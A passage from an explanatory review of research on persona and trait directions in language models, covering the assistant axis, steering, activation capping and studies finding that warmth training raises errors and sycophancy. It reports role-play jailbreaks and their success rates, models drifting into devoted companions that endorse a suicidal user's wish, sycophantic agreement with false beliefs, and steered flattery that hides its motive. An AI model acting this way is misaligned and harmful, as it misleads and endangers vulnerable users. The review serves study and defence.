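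*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) provides more direct evidence that such representations affect how a model treats people. Fuentes and Mueller extracted a direction for expertise from sentences in which users describe themselves as experts or beginners. Adding this direction to a model's activations while it answered questions made its language more complex, and subtracting it made the language simpler. In a test with CVs for an IT job, Google's Gemma 2 2B recommended hiring 50% of candidates without either change, 75% with the direction added and 25% with it subtracted.

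These effects make biases in the representations a practical concern. In one of the models that Deas and McKeown studied, the more a tweet resembled African American Language, a variety of English associated with many Black Americans, the lower it scored on competence (a correlation of −0.52) and, less strongly, on warmth (−0.32). Texts in African American Language also scored lower than versions of the same texts in the English typical of white Americans, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap. Users who write in African American Language may therefore get worse answers, although the study didn't test this directly.

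Deas and McKeown use "impression" as an analogy and do not suggest that the models actively perceive people.

### Representing a trait and having it

The directions that Geng and colleagues found come from replies in which Qwen was playing characters. Just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without being one, a model can depict traits it doesn't have. The directions therefore show how Qwen depicts cunning or kindness, but not how cunning or kind it is when it acts as an assistant.

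Models' descriptions of themselves also suggest that a model can have an orderly representation of how traits go together without giving a coherent account of which ones it has. Prama and colleagues asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 scales from the quiz. As a group, the open models, which included Qwen 2.5-7B, described themselves in noisy and contradictory ways.

The subtraction step removes some of the evidence about the model itself. *ANIMASK* (2026), which simulates story worlds with characters played by language models, describes default dispositions that persist under every character a model plays. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a possible internal counterpart to these dispositions in Gemma 3 4B. When the model played a janitor or a dog, its activations kept a core of features associated with its usual assistant role, but this core was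 missing for characters in stories it wrote.

If a tendency of this kind adds (10, −2) to every reply in the earlier two-number example, the cold average becomes (11, 0) and the warm average becomes (14, 4). Their difference, which gives the direction, is still (3, 4), because anything added equally to the warm and cold replies cancels out in the subtraction.

Researchers could recover some of this information by projecting a model's ordinary replies onto the directions. Geng and colleagues did this only for fictional characters, so their results don't show where Qwen itself would fall. They also studied only one model and did not test whether it uses these directions when it writes.

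*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) shows why the lack of a causal test matters, using a model of the same size and family. Sun and Zhang extracted directions for altruism and forgiveness from layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B, then added multiples of each direction to the activations while the model played games about money, a technique called steering. Steering with the altruism direction raised the amount the model gave away out of $100 from $15 to as much as $55. Steering with the forgiveness direction made the model's explanations sound more forgiving to an AI judge, but the model entrusted less to a partner who had previously kept all the money, and talked about rebuilding confidence gradually. A direction extracted from forgiving language can therefore make a model sound more forgiving while making its choices less forgiving.

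In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found that directions for the Big Five traits were effective for detecting the traits but weaker for steering them.

Stronger evidence about a model's own tendencies would start from what it chooses. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, without asking it to play anyone. They gave each task a score based on these choices and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations. The resulting direction passed three tests:

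- It predicted scores for new tasks, with a correlation of 0.87, or 0.83 when the tasks were on topics left out of the training.
- It followed changes in preference. When a prompt told the model that it adored cheese, for instance, tasks about cheese scored higher.
- It affected choices. When the researchers added enough of the direction to one task's activations and subtracted it from the other's, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they swapped the adding and subtracting, it chose that task only about 1% of the time.

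Even this direction measures preferences that change with the persona the model is playing. When the researchers told the model to play an evil persona, harmful tasks scored higher on the direction than harmless ones, the reverse of the result for the default assistant. A reassuring score for the assistant may therefore not hold after a prompt changes the persona.

A comparable study of warmth would need choices in which being kind differs from sounding kind. In the raisin question, for example, a model can please the dog's owner by agreeing with her or protect her dog by telling her to call a vet. A direction that predicted how a model would make such choices on new questions would be better evidence of the model's intentions towards users than one extracted from friendly characters' dialogue.

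## The main axes of the assistant persona

Most people meet a chatbot only as a helpful assistant, but the model behind it can play many other roles. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the activations for different roles, including the assistant, relate to each other in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Geng's group had found that competence and warmth were the two largest components of a smaller Qwen model's trait directions. In *The Assistant Axis*, the largest component measured how closely a role resembles the default assistant.

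### A map of 275 roles

Each model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, while playing each of 275 roles. The roles ranged from consultants and tutors to pirates, ghosts and hives. Each role had five differently worded instructions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. An AI judge sorted the replies by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers then averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately. These averages gave each model between 377 and 463 data points for the principal component analysis.

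The table lists some of the roles at the two ends of each component. Agreement is the correlation between the roles' positions on two models' components.

| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bohemian, bard / engineer | Bohemian, trickster / evaluator, reviewer | Ghost, hermit / tutor, evaluator | Above 0.92 for every pair |
| Second | Amateur / theorist, synthesizer | Swarm, hive / teenager, amateur | Swarm, hive / teenager, amateur | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma |
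| Third | Philosopher / tutor, instructor | Caregiver, counsellor / hacker, spy | Idealist, altruist / robot, mathematician | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near 0 with Gemma |

Only Qwen's third component looks much like warmth. Lu and colleagues tentatively label it "empathetic" versus "blunt", and label Llama's "passionate" versus "robotic".

The default assistant lies near one end of the first component, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On each of the next nine components, it is at least 27% of the way in from either end. By this measure, the assistant stands out for being unlike a ghost or a bard, not for being especially empathetic.

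Four components are enough to account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. But the components explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations when the models reply to ordinary chat messages. Much of the rest probably reflects the replies' topic and sentence structure.

### Why warmth and competence do not come first

The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. In Gemma and Qwen, the first trait component runs from calm, methodical and conscientious to edgy and mercurial. In Llama, it runs from diplomatic and supportive to petty and bitter, which is closer to warmth. The second component runs roughly from literal and restrained to expressive.

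The third trait component is the most interesting to compare with judgements of people. It correlates at 0.91 between Qwen and Llama, with "empathetic" and "forgiving" at one end and "specialized" and "erudite" at the other. Warmth and one kind of competence are therefore opposite ends of one axis, whereas Rosenberg's students put warmth and competence on separate axes nearly at right angles.

One reason for the difference is the choice of roles and traits, which matters as much here as the choice of items in a questionnaire. Suppose each role had only two numbers, for closeness to the assistant and for warmth. A nurse is at (2, 3), a tutor at (2, 2), an auditor at (2, −2) and a bailiff at (2, −3). These four roles differ only in warmth, so warmth is the first component and accounts for all of the variation. If we add a ghost and a bard at (−6, 1) and a hive and a leviathan at (−6, −1), the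 original four roles keep the same scores, but closeness now has a variance of 16 and warmth only 3.75. Closeness therefore becomes the first component, with 81% of the variation.

The directions also depend on how researchers build them. Geng's group subtracted one set of role-played replies from another, which cancelled out much of the distance from the default assistant. Lu and colleagues kept that distance by averaging the replies for each role without subtracting an opposite. For traits, they subtracted replies that suppressed a trait from replies that expressed it. A model told not to be flippant probably replies much as it does by default, so the direction for "flippant" will also point away from the assistant.

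The two maps are compatible because a model can have directions for warmth and competence even if neither is the largest source of variation among 275 roles.

### What would make an axis natural

An axis is more likely to be a feature of the model, and not just of the list used to find it, if it reappears with new lists, other ways of building the directions, and other models. It should also predict or change the model's behavior when nobody has asked the model to play a role.

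The Assistant Axis passes some of these tests. Its lists of roles and traits each produced a first component with assistant-like qualities at one end, but the lists are not independent because the same team drew up both with help from the same AI model. Another easy check would be to split the roles randomly into halves and see whether both halves give the same components.

In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of the Llama in the main study, the first component did not separate assistant-like roles from the rest. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend defining the assistant axis directly, as the average activations for the default assistant minus those for fully played roles. In the three main models, this direction and the first component have a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 that they are at right angles. The direct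 definition always yields an axis, so the existence of one in a model is not evidence that it is important.

Danilov and colleagues provide support from a different method, a *sparse autoencoder*, which is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small selection of many possible directions, called features. In Gemma 3 4B, two features were active in nearly all requests for stories and most role-play, but in fewer than 8% of ordinary assistant conversations. Suppressing these features made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a character, and strengthening them made it speak more vividly as the character. The researchers chose which settings to compare but did not choose the features by hand.

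A model's natural axes may not match the traits on human questionnaires. When Liu and colleagues compared directions for 20 patterns of behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for organisation and productiveness had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, although both traits belong to conscientiousness. Sincerity and social acceptance, which come from different questionnaires, had a similarity of 0.54. Both involve adjusting what you say to win someone's regard. A model might also have one direction for winning approval and another for protecting people from harm, even though users would call both "warm".

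### Steering along the axis

Steering, the technique that Sun and Zhang used in their money games, follows a simple formula. If **h** is the list of activations at one layer and **v** is the direction scaled to length 1, steering replaces **h** with

**h** + *c***v**

where *c* sets the strength. A negative *c* pushes the other way. In the earlier two-number example, the direction from cold to warm was (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Adding it with *c* = 5 moves the average cold reply from (1, 2) to (4, 6), exactly where the average warm reply was. Real models have many layers after the one that researchers change, so the effect on the text is much harder to predict, and a large enough *c* produces nonsense.

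Steering away from the assistant made all three models Lu tested more likely to take on the identity of a role they were given. Qwen, when asked its name while playing a debugger, normally identified itself as Qwen, a language model. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering towards the assistant made it harder to *jailbreak* the models, that is, to get around their safeguards with a prompt. The researchers used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play someone likely to answer it, such as an extremist. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to these 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering made harmful replies significantly less common, and the models usually still engaged with the question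 but gave a harmless answer.

The axis also has some meaning before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had only learned to predict text, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models wrote more often as supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. Their self-descriptions also more often included words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". The assistant end of the axis therefore seems to include some warmth, along with professionalism and many other qualities.

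### Drift with vulnerable users

A model can also move along the axis during a conversation without anyone steering it, which Lu and colleagues call *persona drift*. They had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code and mostly stayed close when helping with writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

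Where a model's reply falls on the axis seems to depend most on the user's latest message. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Much of the apparent drift may therefore come from users' messages becoming more emotional or more probing as a conversation goes on, rather than from the model slowly slipping out of character.

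A model's earlier replies also have some influence on its persona. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had begun describing itself as conscious, and edited only the stored activations from its own past replies, shifting them along the axis. When they then asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. This was a preliminary test on one conversation, but the text was identical in both conditions, so the words alone can't explain the difference.

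Danilov and colleagues found that a user's strong emotions can also activate the features for immersed role-play in an ordinary assistant conversation. One of the two features was active in about 4% of assistant conversations overall, but in up to 23% when users expressed stress and 16% when they expressed anger. Some of the resulting replies included stage directions. Gemma switched into role-play immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns.

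Drift can make a chatbot sound more affectionate while its advice gets worse. In one of Lu's conversations, a simulated user confided in Qwen and withdrew from other people. Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever", and did not encourage the user to contact anyone else. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, without recognising the risk of suicide. A lonely user might well find the devotion in such replies warm, but a friend with good intentions would have tried to get the user help.

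Distance from the assistant persona makes harmful behaviour more likely but doesn't determine it. When models played a role and were then asked an unrelated harmful question, the position of their first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

### Limiting activations along the axis

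*Activation capping* is a form of steering that acts only when a model has moved too far. It replaces **h** with

**h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − *τ*, 0)

where **v** points towards the assistant, **h** · **v** is the current position along the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *τ* is 4. If the model is at 6, the smaller of 6 − 4 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the model is at 1, the smaller of 1 − 4 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3**v** and brings the model up to 4. All other differences between activations stay the same at that layer.

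Lu and colleagues set the limit, *τ*, at roughly the average position of the default assistant and applied it at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping cut harmful replies to the role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time. They chose the best settings using these same tests, so results on new prompts might be somewhat worse.

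The evidence for vulnerable users is a few replayed conversations, in which the researchers sent the same user messages to the capped models. The replies were still supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama now responded to the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often capping would help or whether real users would respond well to it.

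Capping also assumes that the default assistant persona is a good one. It can stop a model from turning into a devoted companion or a criminal, but it won't correct a fault in the default persona. The chatbot that recommended raisins was polite, confident and eager to help, so it may have been at the assistant end of the axis throughout.

### Monitoring changes during training

Researchers can also use trait directions to detect when fine-tuning has changed a model's character. Chen's group, whose method Geng's group adapted, focused on directions for sycophancy, malice ("evil") and *hallucination*, or making things up. According to Beckmann and Butlin, these directions could be used to predict and control personality changes after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Subtracting the relevant direction from a model's activations suppressed the unwanted behaviour.

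A direction in activation space can track the result of fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning changes a network's weights, the fixed numbers it uses to compute activations. Beckmann and Butlin point out that some fine-tuning methods can in effect add the same list of numbers **b** to the activations for every text. If **b** = *α***v**, where **v** is the direction for malice, the training has the same effect as steering with strength *α*. This would explain how training a model on something as narrow as insecure code can make its answers to unrelated questions malicious.

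Developers can use the same measurement to screen training data. They project both the dataset's replies and the model's own replies to the same prompts onto the sycophancy direction. If the dataset's replies lie further along it than the model's own, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. A reader might miss the problem in a dataset of medical answers that are polite and mostly correct but slightly too ready to agree.

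Fine-tuning shifts a model along the directions for different traits together, so a shift along the sycophancy direction may mean that the model has become more sycophantic or that it has changed in some broader way. To show that a direction is specific to one trait, researchers need to check that it predicts that trait better than the directions for other traits do.

Training could also alter what a direction means. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for four traits, including sycophancy and malice, remained informative across stages of training. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a whole map of traits survives fine-tuning or carries over to another model. Developers would be wise to extract the directions again after substantial training and compare them with the old ones.

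### Sycophancy as a mixture of traits

A single direction for sycophancy may combine several reasons for agreeing with people. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose breaking it down into directions for ordinary personality traits. One of their suggested combinations is

sycophancy ≈ flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness

One combination of traits describes someone who wants harmony and doesn't ask awkward questions. Another adds social self-esteem to patience and subtracts modesty, and describes someone who flatters tactfully to gain standing. Either could lead a chatbot to tell a user what they want to hear. If the proposal is right, developers could reduce the particular cause and leave useful traits such as patience alone.

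The evidence so far is slight. Jain and colleagues compared a sycophancy direction with directions for six broad traits in four small models of at most about 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy direction was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It was also noticeably similar to honesty-humility, although people who score high on that trait flatter less. The researchers suggest that modesty may be responsible, but this is hard to reconcile with their own combination of traits, in which modesty counts against sycophancy.

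Two traits may also have similar directions only because their example texts use similar wording. If the examples for extraversion and sycophancy are both full of enthusiasm, the two directions will partly overlap even if the traits have different causes. Jain and colleagues planned to address this with more varied examples and steering experiments. The steering experiments may be complicated, because *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that some pairs of traits interfere with each other when researchers steer with both.

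### Changing the tone without the intended behaviour

Liu and colleagues measured how models choose between two sensible ways to act, and also tried to steer those choices. For each pattern of behaviour, they built one direction from texts giving the reasons for acting in each way and another from the replies, which described only the action. The two directions in each pair had an average cosine similarity of just 0.37.

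Steering with the directions from reasons effectively changed the models' choices. Across seven models and 20 patterns, the models chose the target option 21% of the time without steering, 83% when steered towards it and 10% when steered away from it. Random directions of the same strength had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B, so the results don't come merely from disturbing the model.

A changed choice is still weak evidence that steering has changed the intended trait. In the same model, steering towards and away from a target pattern shifted choices by an average of 78 percentage points with the direction for that pattern, but also by about 36 points with a direction for an unrelated one. The same choice can also come with different stated reasons. In one scenario, the direction from reasons and the direction from replies both led Llama to leave its groceries in their bags. With the direction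 from reasons, its stated reason was that this felt more spontaneous and flexible, which was the intended style. With the direction from replies, it was that Llama was not in the mood to unpack.

Steering sometimes changes only the model's tone. In a scenario about sincerity, Liu and colleagues steered Llama towards flattering a professor to get something in return. The direction from reasons made it praise the professor's paper and explain that it was doing so to secure a letter. The direction from replies made it announce that it would give honest, respectful feedback, then call the professor a genius. This second response was flattering, but it left out the motive and stated the opposite of the intended choice.

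These are single examples, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice. But the examples fit Sun and Zhang's result for forgiveness, where steering made a model sound more forgiving but act less so. If developers steered a chatbot with a direction taken from kind replies, it might compliment the dog's owner more without changing its advice about raisins.

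## What training for warmth does to accuracy

Developers who want a friendlier chatbot often fine-tune the model instead of steering its activations, hoping to change its manner without affecting its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this works in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. All five models they trained to be warmer became less accurate, and accuracy fell most when the user sounded sad.

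### Five models and 3,667 friendlier replies

Ibrahim and colleagues took their training data from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. They sorted the conversations by type of request, including factual, creative, technical and advice, and sampled equally from each type. They also included conversations in which ChatGPT had refused a request, because training without any refusals might teach a model to stop refusing. The final dataset had 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

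GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in the voice of the user's closest friend, adding empathy, reassurance and informal language. The researchers told it to keep all the facts, and compared 50 rewrites with the originals to check that it had. For example, a reply warning a dog owner about raisins should still give the warning, but more gently.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o, all from 2024, on the rewrites. After two passes through the data, the models' scores on the automatic SocioT warmth measure had nearly levelled off. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer than the original models'.

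Each original model and its warm version then answered questions from four tests in free text:

- **TriviaQA:** general-knowledge trivia
- **TruthfulQA:** questions that invite common misconceptions
- **MedQA:** medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative
- **Disinfo:** questions about conspiracy theories and other false claims

The evaluation used all 125 questions from Disinfo and 500 from each of the other tests. GPT-4o graded the answers. On a sample of 235, its grades matched one human grader's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

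The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) includes a typical failure. When asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, the original version of one model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the version trained for warmth answered that opinions differ.

### How many more mistakes

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between tests and models, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average rise of 7.4 points.

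They also added sentences to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" or a claim that a wrong answer was right. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contains | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions (happiness, anger, sadness) | 8.9 |
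| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief, averaged over all contexts | 11.0 |
| A false belief and any of the three emotions | 12.1 |

Warm models also make more mistakes when the user states no belief, so only part of the 11-point gap for false beliefs is extra sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, reports a gap of 7.6 points for messages without a false belief in the same analysis. Stating a false belief therefore widened the gap by about 3.4 points.

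The measured accuracy gaps between the original and warm models may be slightly too large. The researchers left out replies in which a model declined to answer, except on Disinfo. The original Llama 8B declined 708 medical prompts and its warm version only 56. If the original tended to decline questions it would have got wrong, leaving out those replies makes it look more accurate than it was.

### Where the range of 10 to 30 points comes from

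The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but most of the averages in the table are smaller. The preprint breaks the results down into 90 combinations of model, context, and whether the user stated a false belief, each averaged over the four tests. The increase is at least 10 points in only about a third of these combinations, nearly all of them for Mistral Small or Qwen. For GPT-4o, the increase is roughly 2 to 8 points.

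The largest rise in that breakdown is for Qwen with a sad user who states a false belief:

| Message to Qwen | Original model's errors | Warm model's errors | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.3% | 27.0% | 9.7 | 56% |
| Sadness and a false belief | 23.2% | 50.7% | 27.5 | 119% |

In the second row, the warm model makes 27.5 more mistakes per 100 answers than the original, which more than doubles the error rate. The press release describes the headline range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", but the range is in percentage points, and that wording describes a relative increase. A 30% relative increase would raise an error rate of 23.2% to only 30.2%. The average relative increase across the four tests was about 60%, so the press release understates the effect.

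### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style of the training text, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several further tests.

Most warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Their extra mistakes therefore don't come from a general loss of knowledge or reasoning, and a developer who ran only these tests would have missed the problem. The exception was Llama 8B, whose MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.2%, though its accuracy on the plain factual questions barely changed. These tests also differ from the main ones in format, so a model might still pick the right option from a list but be less likely to state it in a friendly conversation.

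The warm and original models refused harmful requests about equally often on AdvBench, a set of direct requests for harmful help. This suggests the training didn't simply weaken the models' safeguards. But the training data deliberately included refusals, and other ways of training for warmth may be less safe. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four small models on warm rewrites of ShareGPT replies, and two became easier to jailbreak. Training on a standard collection of empathetic dialogues had larger effects. For example, it raised the jailbreak success rate against Qwen 2.5 7B from 40% to 75%.

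Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the original models. Each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, perhaps partly because the grader accepted an answer if any part of it was right. The difference in length would account for about half a point of the 7.4-point increase in errors, and adjusting for length in the study leaves an increase of 7.0 points. But total length doesn't measure how much of a reply is information, and a reply that opens with two sentences of sympathy has less room for the answer.

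The researchers also trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold (direct, concise and unemotional) versions of the same replies. The resulting models ranged from 3 points less accurate than the originals to 13 points more accurate, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always reduce accuracy. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual errors introduced in the warm replies would probably have remained in the cold ones.

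Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold replies differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. Cold training may teach a model to state its answer plainly, which could itself improve accuracy and hide some of the harm caused by fine-tuning. Answers written at five levels of warmth for *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) show how hard it is to vary warmth alone. Software that used only seven surface features sorted these answers into cold, neutral and warm with 65.6% accuracy, compared with 40% for always guessing one of the larger groups. Word count alone gave 48.3% accuracy.

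Finally, the researchers took three models that hadn't been trained for warmth and told them to be warm in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Qwen became less accurate in every condition, by 2 to 12 points, so the effect doesn't depend on changing a model's weights. But in the preprint, Llama 70B became slightly more accurate in 15 of 18 conditions. The three exceptions combined a false belief with sadness, anger or high stakes.

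*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results with the same prompt. The prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. It halved Llama 8B's accuracy on a test of medical reasoning but raised its GSM8K mathematics score from 39% to 65%. That improvement probably has little to do with warmth. Ibrahim's group measured the same Llama model at 77% on GSM8K, and Shi's group got the 39% with a comparison prompt that called for direct, concise answers, which may have stopped the model from working through the steps.

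### Training on replies with their original tone

A better control would be a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. Shi and colleagues tested this with three small models and 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, about ten times as many as in the original study. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

The first three columns of figures below show average accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA before and after this training. The last column comes from a separate experiment with different training data.

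| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Warm replies to test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 62% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 62% | 61% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63% | 54% | 58% | 63% |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average, and training on the warm ones lowered it by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not from warmth. In the experiment shown in the last column, they used 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of the datasets behind their tests. Training on warm replies to these questions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

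This seriously challenges the idea that warmth explains the whole 7.4 points, at least in small models. The evidence is weaker for larger models, because cold training on ShareGPT conversations did little or no harm to Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the original study used free-text answers.

The study also does not overturn the finding on sycophancy. In its sycophancy test, models give opinions on politics, philosophy and research after the user has stated a view. All three models sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time even before training, so training for warmth could barely raise the rate. Shi and colleagues tested some models with emotional messages, but not the ones they had trained on ShareGPT.

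*emergent sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, trained separate models on different versions of GPT-4o's answers to 2,500 ShareGPT questions. The versions included the unchanged answers, warm and cold rewrites, and answers with added emojis or compliments. Another AI system then played a user who became increasingly deluded over ten steps. The model trained on warm rewrites went along with the delusions more than the one trained on unchanged answers, and the model trained on cold rewrites went along with them less.

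For example, when the user saw signs pointing to a particular person, the warm model encouraged them to trust their intuition, while the model with the unchanged tone suggested staying open to other outcomes. But the author found most transcripts more similar than different, and the test had only nine scripts.

The author also had trouble reproducing the original result on false beliefs. In this attempt, telling the model a wrong answer made its answers better about as often as it made them worse. The author did not have the original code or data, so the attempt may have differed in an important way.

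Grading may also be a problem. One TruthfulQA question is what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, and "bad luck" counts as wrong. In the author's attempt, the grader also marked answers wrong when they only reported that people *say* it brings bad luck. If warm models are more inclined to mention what people believe, such grading may explain some of their extra errors on this test.

The most useful next experiment would add a control with the original tone to the Nature study, using the same five models and the same tests, including the messages from sad users with false beliefs.

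### Why warmth might reduce accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that models learn from human conversation, in which people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to avoid hurting each other. A model that becomes more likely to write like a caring friend may pick up these habits. The other is that people who rate replies during preference training reward warmth even when the reply is wrong, so the model learns to put harmony before accuracy.

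The large effect of sadness fits both explanations, since people are gentler with someone who is upset, both when answering and when rating answers. The closeness result fits the first explanation less well, because people also tell white lies to those they are close to, yet messages that expressed closeness to the model did not significantly widen the gap.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could start with a model that has only learned to predict text, then train one copy on warm replies and another on neutral replies with the same content. If human conversation is enough to cause the effect, the warm copy should make more mistakes even without preference training. If raters are responsible, the gap should appear, or grow, only after preference training.

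People would have to write the replies for this test, because GPT-4o has had preference training and could pass its habits on through the rewrites. The text-only model should also date from before chatbots were common, or its training data will include many of their replies from the web.

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) prompted 13 small models to play 275 personas. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas agreed more with users' opinions. The link was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.87, while GPT-OSS 20B showed the reverse (−0.48). Because all the models had been further trained as assistants, the study can't show whether they learned the link from that training or from human writing about agreeable characters. Most models also agreed with users less when playing a persona than by default.

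The LessWrong post proposes another mechanism. A language model writes its reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on those before it. Once a reply opens by telling users they are right to trust their instincts, a correction no longer follows naturally. Researchers could test this by starting the original model's reply with a warm model's opening sentence and letting the original continue. If its accuracy falls to the warm model's level, the opening is enough to explain the mistakes.

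In the experiment with compliments, prompting GPT-4o to begin with a compliment increased sycophancy much more than training it on otherwise unchanged replies with a compliment added at the start. The trained model seems to have learned to give the compliment and then answer as if it hadn't.

### Training for replies that are warm and honest

If warmth and inaccuracy are linked only because they occur together in the training data, developers could supply data in which warm replies are also accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

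Cheung and Yang tried something similar for refusals. They rewrote the users' messages in ShareGPT conversations to be sceptical and blunt, and the replies to be warm and calming without endorsing harmful ideas. All four models trained on these pairs became harder to jailbreak, and their replies scored as warmer. When the researchers rewrote only the users' messages, safety improved but the replies did not become warmer.

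These results concern harmful requests, not false beliefs, and the models' general-knowledge scores fell slightly. The scoring also relied on phrases typical of refusals. In one example, a user asks for torture methods, and the model provides none but doesn't firmly refuse. It politely says it isn't sure what the user means and offers to help if the user explains.

Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task. In their smaller dataset, replies were direct for mathematics, firm for users seeking agreement, professional for medical and safety questions, and warm only for emotional support. They compared models trained on this mixture with models trained on uniformly warm replies to the same messages, using MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

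| Model | Honesty before training | Warm replies | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The models trained on warm replies were less honest in every case, though they kept nearly all of their factual accuracy. This fits the original finding better than the title of Shi's paper suggests. However, the honesty test has only 125 questions, and its scores moved erratically in the ShareGPT experiment, where Qwen's score roughly doubled whatever the tone of the replies.

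Matching the tone to the task also lowered average accuracy on the three factual tests by about two points, slightly more than uniform warmth did, and it did not reliably make replies more empathetic. In a preliminary run with one model, Shi and colleagues instead rewarded empathy directly, along with reply length and quality. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell.

### Tests on models from 2026

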